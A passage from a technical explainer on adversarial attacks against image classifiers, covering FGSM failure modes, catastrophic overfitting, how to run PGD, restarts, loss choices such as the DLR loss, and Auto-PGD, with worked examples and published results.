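Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ changes the loss by 20δ − 500δ². For δ = 8/255, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.63, but the actual rise is 0.14. A shorter step of 0.02 would have raised the loss by 0.20, the maximum. FGSM goes past it because a single gradient gives the slope at the starting point but not how far away the maximum is.

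FGSM can still be exact when the gradient changes. If each entry of the gradient keeps its sign everywhere in the ball, moving any pixel value further in the FGSM direction raises the loss, so the corner it reaches is the maximum. FGSM can miss the maximum when an entry changes sign within the ball.

Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient and projecting back onto S after each one. At small budgets the two often found similar adversarial examples. As the budget grew, the PGD perturbations aligned less with the original gradient. Some had a negative dot product with it, so they raised the loss even though the linear approximation predicted a fall.

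*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures how much the loss gradient changes within the ball using gradient alignment. This is the cosine of the angle between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball, averaged over many inputs. It is 1 if the loss is linear inside the ball and about 0 if the two gradients are nearly perpendicular. For ResNet-18, a common image network, it was 0.85 before any training.

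### Label leaking

Adversarial training needs a new perturbation each time it uses a training image. PGD multiplies the computation by roughly the number of steps, whereas FGSM adds much less because it needs only one extra gradient. However, a model trained with FGSM can learn to resist that attack without becoming robust.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained an ImageNet classifier on a mixture of clean and FGSM images. An FGSM attack at 8/255 made the test images easier to classify, raising the classifier's accuracy on them from 76.6% to 88.7%.

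They named this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the gradient, so the pattern it adds to the image depends on y. Because the pattern is simple and predictable, the model can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that does not use y and instead targets the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. This training still gave almost no protection against repeated steps. At 8/255, accuracy under an iterated version of that attack was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary model.

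*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes that the correct label is essential, because it observed the effect with attacks that did not use the label. It also found that, for some budgets, a full step in the one-step direction slightly lowered the loss, and it offers this as another possible reason for the effect. If this is the reason, the model has changed its gradient so that the attack moves the wrong way, and it need not have learned any code for the label.

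Mądry and colleagues found the same overfitting on smaller images when they trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets. Those networks had no robustness to PGD and did poorly on clean images too.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM training can also work for a while and then fail abruptly. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the paper's model trained with plain FGSM finished with 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under PGD.

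Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked one such run. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Gradient alignment dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Until then, the single step had done nearly as well as PGD, whose average loss had never been more than 1.05 times that of FGSM.

Training against FGSM lowers the loss at just one corner of the cube for each image. Training can do this by lowering the loss throughout the cube, as intended, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at x leads to a harmless corner. The collapse occurs when training switches from the first solution to the second.

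Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same switch in a very small network with one layer of four filters. After the collapse, one filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify any such filter in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues proposed starting the FGSM step from a random point in the ball, which raised robust accuracy against PGD attacks from zero to 44%, or 46% with a slightly longer step. They suggested that random starts help by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but moving each final perturbation to a corner of the cube, which removed the variety. Robust accuracy was almost unchanged, at 50.6% compared with 50.5%.

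They argue that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start did about as well as FGSM with one, at 45.4% compared with 45.6%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) gives a different reason, that random starts let a model recover after a collapse begins. In its experiments, plain FGSM training also stayed robust if a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse. The two explanations are compatible, but random starts don't always prevent collapse. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), they only delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

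Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, targets misalignment more directly by adding a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at x and at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget they tried, up to 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. This is good evidence that misalignment helps cause the collapse and is not just a symptom of it. However, GradAlign makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM, so it loses much of the time saved by taking a single step.

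### Explanations and remedies since 2025

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the single step and change the loss that training minimises. They approximate the loss as a linear function of the logits instead of the pixels. With f for the logits on the clean image and Δ for the change that the perturbation causes in them, they prove that

**L(f + Δ) ≤ L(f) + Δ · ∇L(f) + ¼‖Δ‖₂²**

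The last term bounds the error of the linear approximation, because the cross-entropy has bounded curvature in the logits. Training on the right-hand side discourages large changes in the logits, and it improved the robustness of several fast methods. The guarantee applies only to the perturbation that the single step found, so the loss at another perturbation in S can still exceed the right-hand side.

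In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) return to an idea close to label leaking. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a particular answer whenever a trigger pattern is present. They argue that FGSM perturbations of a collapsed model contain a trigger pattern for each class, which the model uses to identify the class. Their collapsed CIFAR-10 model, trained at 16/255, classified 76.62% of FGSM images correctly and 0.00% of PGD images. Fine-tuning on clean images helped, but the collapse soon returned. Penalising weights far from their layer's average kept training stable.

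*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) examined why training does not reverse the collapse. Pan saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches, along with a running average of recent weights. Over the 100 batches of the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% of the robustness. Because the training loss is almost the same at both sets of weights, minimising it does almost nothing to move the network back.

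The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan reset the model to them whenever validation accuracy under PGD dropped more than 8 points below its best. Pan also used a training loss that penalises differences between the logits on clean and perturbed images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, compared with none of four with resets. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%, but PGD training took about twice as long as Pan's method.

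The evidence for the reset is thin, because only one of those four runs triggered it. That run finished at 50.61%, whereas the same run with a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 reset one epoch later and finished at 7.94%. Pan calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also fails with plain FGSM training, where the averaged weights eventually lose their robustness too. In one further run, accuracy under PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so nothing triggered the reset.

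## Running projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces FGSM's single full step with a series of shorter ones and computes a new gradient before each. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, call it the most popular way to test robustness.

### The algorithm

The tester first chooses a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of runs R. For an input x with correct label y and an ℓ∞ budget ε, one run goes as follows.

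1. Choose a starting perturbation δ. It is either zero or a random point of the ball, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between −ε and ε and x + δ clipped to valid pixel values.
2. Run the model on x + δ, compute the loss, and use backpropagation to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ.
3. Take a step of size α along the signs of the gradient: w = δ + α × sign(g).
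4. Project w onto the ball by cutting each coordinate back to between −ε and ε.
5. Clip each value of x + w to between 0 and 1. The result is the new x + δ.
6. Check the label that the model predicts for the new x + δ. If it is not y, save δ, record the input as broken and stop.
7. Otherwise return to line 2, or stop if the run has taken T steps.

Lines 2 to 5 fit into one formula:

**x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = clip( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )**

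Here x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the perturbed input after t steps, and "clip" restricts coordinate i to the interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε).

The limits in that interval depend on the original input x, which stays fixed. Clipping around the previous point instead lets the perturbation grow with every step and soon leave S. The gradient must be computed at the current point, because reusing the gradient from x at every step moves the input in a straight line to the FGSM corner.

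The check in line 6 adds almost no computation. The model has to process the new point anyway to compute the next gradient, so only the last step of a run needs an extra pass through the network.

For an ℓ2 budget, line 3 becomes w = δ + α × g / ‖g‖₂, and line 4 shortens w to length ε if it is longer.

### Why a climbing method is called descent

The attack raises the loss L by stepping along its gradient, so "projected gradient ascent" would be the plainer name. Mądry and colleagues describe it as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, −L, following the usual practice in optimisation books of stating problems as minimisation. The two descriptions are equivalent because gradient descent steps against the gradient of the function it lowers, and a step against the gradient of −L is a step along the gradient of L.

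The ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, explain this as steepest ascent with step length measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Each PGD step is therefore an FGSM step of size α from the current point, and a single step of size ε from x is FGSM itself.

When the model is very confident, gradient entries can be tiny, and a step proportional to them would hardly change the input. A sign step instead moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient entry by exactly α. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size easier to set.

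Haldar and Song treat PGD as an approximation of a continuous path that climbs the loss. Inside the cube-shaped ball, the path follows the gradient. When a coordinate reaches its limit and the gradient still points outwards, that coordinate stays fixed while the others keep moving, so the path moves along a face of the cube. The loss never falls along the continuous path, but it can fall in a PGD run because a finite step can overshoot.

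The path ends either at a local maximum, where no small allowed move raises the loss, or at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still rises in some directions. Random noise almost surely moves the search off a saddle point, but it does not move it from a low local maximum to a higher one. Haldar and Song prove that a version of the path that avoids saddle points leads to "the best point-wise attack", but they check only the conditions for a local maximum, so a better perturbation may exist elsewhere in the ball.

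### A two-variable example

Suppose an attacker can change two pixel values, and let u and v be the changes divided by the budget. The allowed set is then the square where u and v both lie between −1 and 1. Let the loss be

**u + 0.2v − 1.2uv**

and suppose the predicted label becomes wrong when the loss exceeds 1.8. The gradient is (1 − 1.2v, 0.2 − 1.2u).

At the origin the gradient is (1, 0.2), so both signs are positive and FGSM takes one full step to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 1.2 there, but the product term cancels the gain and the actual loss is 0. A second full step would lead back to the origin, so more steps of that size would never help.

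PGD with a step size of 0.5 starts in the same direction and then turns.

| Steps taken | Point (u, v) | Loss | Gradient at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (1, 0.2) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | (1, −1) |
| 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | (1.6, −1) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | 2.0 | (2.2, −1) |

Raising v increases the loss only while u is below 1/6. After the first step u is 0.5, so the second gradient entry is negative and the search starts to lower v. The third step leads to (1.5, −0.5), outside the square, and projection moves it back to (1, −0.5). The predicted label becomes wrong at the fourth step, so a tester who stopped after three would have counted this input as robust.

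The point (1, −1) is the true maximum. The loss is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its maximum over the square must be at a corner, and the other three corners have lower losses of 0.4, 0 and −2.4.

The same search can also start at (−0.8, 0.9). The gradient there is (−0.08, 1.16), so the first step leads to (−1.3, 1.4), and projection moves it to (−1, 1), where the loss is 0.4. The gradient at that corner is (−0.2, 1.4), which pushes both coordinates out of the square. Projection undoes every later step, so the search stays at (−1, 1).

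The remedy is to run the attack again from a different starting point. With uniformly random starts and steps of 0.5, 68% of runs reach (1, −1), 15% end at (−1, 1), and 17% jump back and forth between two points, which can happen when the step size is fixed. A single run therefore fails 32% of the time, while five independent runs all fail only about 0.3% of the time.

### Step size, steps and restarts

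A large step crosses the ball quickly but overshoots, while a small one needs many repetitions. A pixel value that starts at one end of its interval has to move 2ε to reach the other, so the step size times the number of steps, α × T, should be at least 2ε. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against an attack with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Those steps can move a value by at most 14/255, slightly less than the interval's width of 16/255. Their 20-step test attack could cross the interval two and a half times.

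More steps usually bring diminishing returns. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, attacked small networks that classify 28 × 28 images of clothing and found that the average loss levelled off before the twentieth step. *MemLoss* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 52.23% for a CIFAR-10 model after 40 steps, and only a slight further drop with more steps or restarts.

These results do not make 20 or 40 steps a safe default. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 pretrained image networks. One network kept 60.1% of its correct answers after 10 steps but 8.4% after 200, while another lost only 2.0 percentage points over the same increase in steps.

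A run that starts at x is deterministic on most models, so repeating it gives the same result. Random starts make repetition worthwhile, and they also move the first gradient away from x, where training may have bent the loss surface. If a random start breaks an input with probability p, then R independent starts break it with probability

**1 − (1 − p)ᴿ**

If one run has a 10% chance of finding an adversarial example, twenty starts raise that chance to 88%, but they raise a 0.1% chance only to 2%. Restarts therefore find adversarial examples that one run misses by bad luck, but do little to find those that nearly every run misses.

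Published settings vary a good deal.

| Source | Data and budget | Steps | Step size | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 1 or 20 |
| Mądry and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 20 | 2/255 | 1 |
| *MemLoss* | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 40 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Durgule | Fashion-MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.1 or 0.2 | 20 | ε/4 | 3 |
| Huang and colleagues | ImageNet-100, ℓ2 0.25 | 10 to 200 | ε/4 and ε/10 | 5 for each step size |

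A claim that a model is "robust to PGD" means little without these numbers, because two PGD evaluations of the same model with the same S can give different accuracies when the numbers differ.

### Counting an input as broken

An input counts as broken if the model mislabels any point reached in any run. The tester records whether each input is broken, checking the unchanged x first, and runs each restart only on the inputs that are still unbroken. The share of inputs unbroken at the end is the measured robust accuracy.

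Testers who check only the last point of each run can miss successes at earlier steps. A step can overshoot and lower the loss again. Even when the loss keeps rising, the predicted label can change back to the correct one, because with more than two classes a correctly classified point can have a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one. Huang and colleagues pool the final points from all runs and step sizes and add the one-step perturbation, which finds more successful attacks than a single run would. However, they would still count an input as having withstood the attack if it was misclassified only at intermediate points.

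Averaging accuracy over runs is a worse mistake. Suppose three runs each break 40 of 100 images, with 30 images broken by all three runs and another 10 broken only by that run. The average accuracy is 60%, but the runs together have broken 60 images, so worst-case accuracy is at most 40%.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) shows the effect of random restarts. Its main results averaged the attack's success rate over several runs. Giving each input three random starts instead raised the success rate on all the datasets used. The averages had therefore overstated the networks' robustness, but the same kind of network was still the more robust of the two studied.

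The step at which each input first fails is also worth recording. In Durgule's tests at ε = 0.1, a network without adversarial training mostly failed at the first update, and after three 20-step runs it classified none of the 10,000 test images correctly. An adversarially trained network failed at scattered points throughout the run and still classified 72.98% of the images correctly.

Durgule argues that average loss is a poor guide to robustness, but the reported figures do not establish this. The argument rests on two adversarially trained networks with similar loss curves and very different robust accuracies, 8.35% and 68.24%. The curves come from attacks at ε = 0.1, but those accuracies come from attacks at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the accuracies were also close, at 72.98% and 75.26%.

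### The loss surface around an image

PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, so its value as a test depends on how much higher the other maxima are. Mądry and colleagues studied this experimentally.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" describes an experiment on five example images from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, using both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks. PGD was started from 100,000 uniformly random points in the ℓ∞ ball around each image, and each run continued until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses fell within a narrow range, with none far above the rest. The whole range was much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

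The runs had not all arrived at the same place. The distances between the maxima were close to the distance between two random points of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, that distance is about

**8/255 × √(2 × 3072 / 3) ≈ 1.42**

if one ignores the limits on pixel values. The angles between the maxima were close to 90°. Along the straight line from one maximum to another, the loss dipped in the middle, though it stayed considerably higher than at a random point. Each ball therefore holds many separate maxima of nearly equal height. In the two-variable example, by contrast, the two local maxima have losses of 2.0 and 0.4.

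If most local maxima are about equally high, one run reaches most of the loss that any number of runs would reach. Restarts can still lower accuracy noticeably while adding very little loss, because when an image's maxima all have losses near the point where the predicted label changes, only some of them give a wrong label.

### The first-order adversary

A first-order attack uses only the value of the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the narrow range of losses that no first-order attack will find significantly better local maxima than PGD does. If they are right, a network that resists PGD should also resist every other first-order attack, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

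They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing time can break it, even though unlimited computation would. Limiting the attacker to gradients is a similar restriction, and they considered it reasonable because nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning are solved with first-order methods. They then wrote of "guaranteed" robustness against "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches".

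The experiments do not guarantee that projected gradient descent finds the highest loss in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss than the ones it found might exist, and argued only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them. They repeat the caveat in their 2018 lecture notes.

If 100,000 random starts never reach a much higher maximum, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 starts would. Such a maximum could still exist, because in 3,072 dimensions even a wide region can have a tiny volume. A smaller cube that covers 99% of the width of the ball along every axis fills only 0.99³⁰⁷² of it, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Random restarts would almost never find a maximum that attracts PGD only from a region of that volume.

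The study also covered few images and only two kinds of training. Other defences can shape the loss surface so that gradients do not help PGD find high-loss perturbations, and a failed PGD run on such a model is weak evidence of robustness. The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients.

### The attack results of 2017

To support the conjecture, Mądry and colleagues attacked their own adversarially trained networks in several ways. The results below are for MNIST with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

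| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The single 40-step run lowered accuracy by 5.6 points and the largest search lowered it by 9.5, so the single run missed at least two-fifths of the adversarial examples that the largest search found. Adding steps was a more efficient use of computation than adding runs. Going from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by another 1.4 points with two and a half times the computation, while going from one run to 20 lowered it by another 2.8 points with 20 times the computation.

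Three other 40-step attacks, which used a different loss function or aimed at a chosen wrong label, left accuracy between 92.7% and 94.0%. Attacks computed on another network and transferred to this one left accuracy at 95.4% or higher. All of these were weaker than PGD with restarts, as the conjecture predicts.

For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways.

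| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

A tester who used only FGSM would have ranked the FGSM-trained network first by a wide margin, although it had just overfitted to that attack. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls from 56.1% to 50.0% to 45.8% as the attacks get stronger. The last figure was high for its time, but a 2024 model on the RobustBench leaderboard keeps 68.94% accuracy at the same perturbation budget, under stronger attacks.

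The *MNIST challenge* (2017) then tested the conjecture publicly. Mądry and colleagues invited anyone to attack another adversarially trained MNIST network at the same budget of 0.3, and later released its weights. One run of 100-step PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 92.52%, and 50 runs reduced it to 89.62%. The strongest attack submitted, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%, and the contest closed in May 2022.

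Nearly four years of outside effort lowered accuracy under attack by 1.62 points, less than the 2.90 points restarts had achieved earlier. For this one network, the conjecture was roughly but not exactly right, because several of the attacks that beat PGD also used gradients. One of them, a version of PGD that chooses its starting points more cleverly, reduced accuracy to 88.13%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.25%. More than one image in a hundred withstood 5,000 gradient steps of PGD but could be broken by other methods.

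### What a search costs

Each step needs one forward pass through the network, to compute the loss, and one backward pass, to compute the gradient. For N inputs, the upper limit is therefore

**N × T × R forward and backward passes**

The 20-step attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes at most 200,000 pairs of forward and backward passes, about as many as four epochs on the training set of 50,000 images. The largest MNIST search, with 20 runs of 100 steps each, takes up to 20 million pairs, or more than 300 epochs on the MNIST training set.

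Weak models take little computation to test if the attack on each input stops at the first wrong label, because most of their inputs are misclassified after a few steps. Stopping early saves much less on robust models, because every input that stays correctly classified uses all T × R steps.

Running time grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Huang and colleagues attacked their 42 networks with 994 images each, which took 2.15 hours on a graphics processor with 10 steps and 41.03 hours with 200 steps, or 19 times as long for 20 times as many steps. Broad comparisons therefore often use short attacks or a small sample of images.

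In adversarial training with seven PGD steps, each batch needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one. Mądry and colleagues used a single random start per image during training because the image gets a new start the next time it is used.

Danskin's theorem partly justifies training on the perturbations that PGD finds. If the loss is smooth and a single δ maximises it, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to the weights is the ordinary gradient computed at x + δ, so the weight update can treat δ as fixed. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, since their losses have kinks and PGD may stop at a local maximum. An update computed at a local maximum still lowers the loss there, but it may not lower the loss at a higher maximum that PGD missed.

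## Choosing the loss, the step size and the mix of attacks

More steps and restarts help little if the attack maximises an unsuitable loss or uses the wrong step size. Croce and Hein compared both choices on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, with five runs of 100 steps per attack. With the fixed step size that worked best overall, PGD on the cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.84%, while PGD on two losses computed directly from the logits reduced it to 50.42% and 50.47%. Adapting the step size during the run lowered the three averages by a further 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points. Changing the loss therefore had a larger average effect than adapting the step size, although both effects varied greatly between models.

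### Why the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

Write zᵢ for the logit of class i, pᵢ for its probability and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient of the cross-entropy is then

**∇L = sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ × (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y)**

Each term in brackets is the direction that raises a wrong class's score most quickly relative to the correct one. The cross-entropy weights each term by the probability of that wrong class. These weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the gradient is close to zero when the model gives the correct class a probability very close to 1.

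Dividing a model's logits by ten never changes its decision, but it can change its confidence a great deal. If the first class is correct and the logits are (30, 10, 0), then 1 − p_y is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class. Dividing these logits by ten gives (3, 1, 0) and raises 1 − p_y to 0.16.

An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic a tiny gradient would not harm it. But networks usually compute in single precision, with about seven significant digits, so a correct-class probability of 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹ rounds to exactly 1. The computed gradient then loses the part that lowers the correct class's logit and keeps only the part that raises the logits of the other classes. If the correct class's logit exceeds the others by more than about 100, the other classes' probabilities round to zero as well, so every gradient entry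 is zero and PGD does not move.

Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model on which this happened for almost every coordinate. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%, and PGD on the cross-entropy lowered it to 78.94% with each of three step sizes. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss made the same attack far more effective, and their full set of attacks lowered the accuracy to 40.22%.

The cross-entropy can also rise without the predicted label becoming wrong, as the 1,000-class example showed. This can happen when several wrong classes have similar probabilities, because the gradient then averages the directions that favour each of them.

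### Losses computed from the logits

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven objectives for pushing an input into a chosen class. The most effective one used the difference between two logits. The version for an attack that accepts any wrong label is the Carlini-Wagner or margin loss:

**L_margin = (highest zᵢ with i ≠ y) − z_y**

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two logits, without a probability factor that could shrink it. The loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and an extreme scale could cause numerical problems for it too.

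To remove that dependence, Croce and Hein divide by another difference of logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

**L_DLR = −(z_y − highest zᵢ with i ≠ y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)**

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. Adding a constant to all the logits, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, changes neither this ratio nor the predicted label. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

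| Quantity | Logits (30, 10, 0) | Logits (3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p_y | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.16 |
| Cross-entropy | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.17 |
| Margin loss | 10 − 30 = −20 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| DLR loss | −20/30 = −0.67 | −2/3 = −0.67 |

Because of the denominator, an attack can raise the DLR loss by pushing down the third-largest logit, which does nothing to change the label. This does little harm in practice. Across the 43 models and all the versions of PGD, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and never more than 5 points better.

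No single loss gives the strongest attack on every model. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, maximising the cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 44.56%, about a point lower than maximising the margin loss did. On another CIFAR-10 model, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.48%, while a targeted DLR attack reduced it to 0.00%, so a tester who uses only one loss risks overestimating robust accuracy by more than 89 percentage points.

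In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) propose using the difference between the probabilities of the correct class and its strongest rival as the loss, instead of the difference between their logits. They show that the gradient of this loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the rival's. On 29 highly ranked models, their attack was stronger than the other single attacks they tried. However, all 29 had adversarial training, which usually makes a model less confident. When a model is very confident, with logits such as (30, 10, 0), both probabilities barely change as the logits change, so the gradient nearly vanishes, much as the cross-entropy gradient does.

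### Aiming at one wrong class

The margin loss is computed from whichever wrong class currently scores highest, but another class may be easier to reach. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class t and maximises z_t − z_y, and the tester repeats it for several targets. Any wrong label counts as a success, even if it is not t. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a substitute for trying every target that needs less computation but is often less accurate.

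The DLR loss needs a different denominator when it has a target:

**L_targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)**

With the original denominator, the loss for targeting the third-ranked class would be −1 at every correctly classified point where that class ranks third, so its gradient there would be zero. If we add a fourth logit of −1 to the example, the logits are (3, 1, 0, −1) and the new denominator is 3.5. The loss is then −2/3.5 = −0.57 for the second class and −3/3.5 = −0.86 for the third.

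Croce and Hein compared nine runs of a targeted DLR attack, one per target class, with five untargeted runs. The targeted attack reduced accuracy further in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.5 points. Some of the gain may come from the extra computation of four more runs.

Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 in ImageNet, where the usual choice is the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, instead choose the classes with the smallest estimated distance to the decision boundary, which is the gap between the correct class's logit and the wrong class's logit divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. For example, if "cat" trails the correct class by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while "truck" trails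 by 6 and its gap closes at a rate of 6, the estimated distances are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". "Truck" is therefore chosen ahead of "cat" despite its lower logit.

This estimate is exact for linear models under ℓ2 and approximate for neural networks. It led to successful attacks on ImageNet images through classes ranked only 18th and 52nd by logit. The method's main benefit is speed, and its effect on measured accuracy has been small. According to RobustBench, it lowered the accuracy of one CIFAR-100 model from 42.67% to 42.66% and another from 38.83% to 38.77%, which is one image and six images out of 10,000.

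### Auto-PGD

The best fixed step size varies between models. In one of Croce and Hein's tests, increasing the step from ε/10 to 2ε lowered a model's measured accuracy from 17.04% to 4.39%. On another model, the same change raised measured accuracy from 62.01% to 63.15%. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the tester only has to choose the number of steps.

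For an ℓ∞ budget, each APGD update has two lines:

**w = project( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + η × sign(g) )**

**x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = project( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + 0.75 × (w − x⁽ᵗ⁾) + 0.25 × (x⁽ᵗ⁾ − x⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾) )**

The upper line is an ordinary PGD step of size η. The lower line takes three-quarters of that step and adds a quarter of the previous move. This added term, called momentum, dampens sudden reversals. If a pixel value has just risen by 0.02 and the new PGD step would lower it by 0.02, it falls by only 0.01.

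The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball along each coordinate. APGD then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long early intervals leave time to explore the set, and the short later ones allow finer adjustment. At each checkpoint, APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
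- The last checkpoint left η unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since then.

The condition on the highest loss catches cycles that the 75% rule misses. Suppose the loss rises for three steps, falls back on the fourth, and then repeats the pattern. Exactly 75% of the steps raise the loss, yet the search never improves on its best point.

After each halving, the search resumes from the point with the highest loss found so far in the run. Eight halvings would reduce the step from 2ε to ε/128.

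APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models with the cross-entropy loss, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models on which the large step size of 2ε worked best. Croce and Hein suggest that the gradients of these models are misleading, so large steps act as a kind of random search.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, allowing at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations found by any of the attacks, where 100% means it matched all of them. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, targeted APGD scored 97.6%, untargeted APGD 97.5% and iterated FGSM 94.6%. No attack that came first in any norm used a fixed step size. APGD's lead over iterated FGSM did not hold on ImageNet, where iterated FGSM scored 98% and APGD 97%.

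An attack's implementation can matter more than its algorithm. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, APGD scored 97% in one software library and 39.1% in its original implementation. The library defaults to the DLR loss, while the original used cross-entropy, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of other differences in the code. For ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10, a third implementation scored about 26% instead of 90.9% because its default of five restarts used up the allowed passes too early.

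### How AutoAttack combines four attacks

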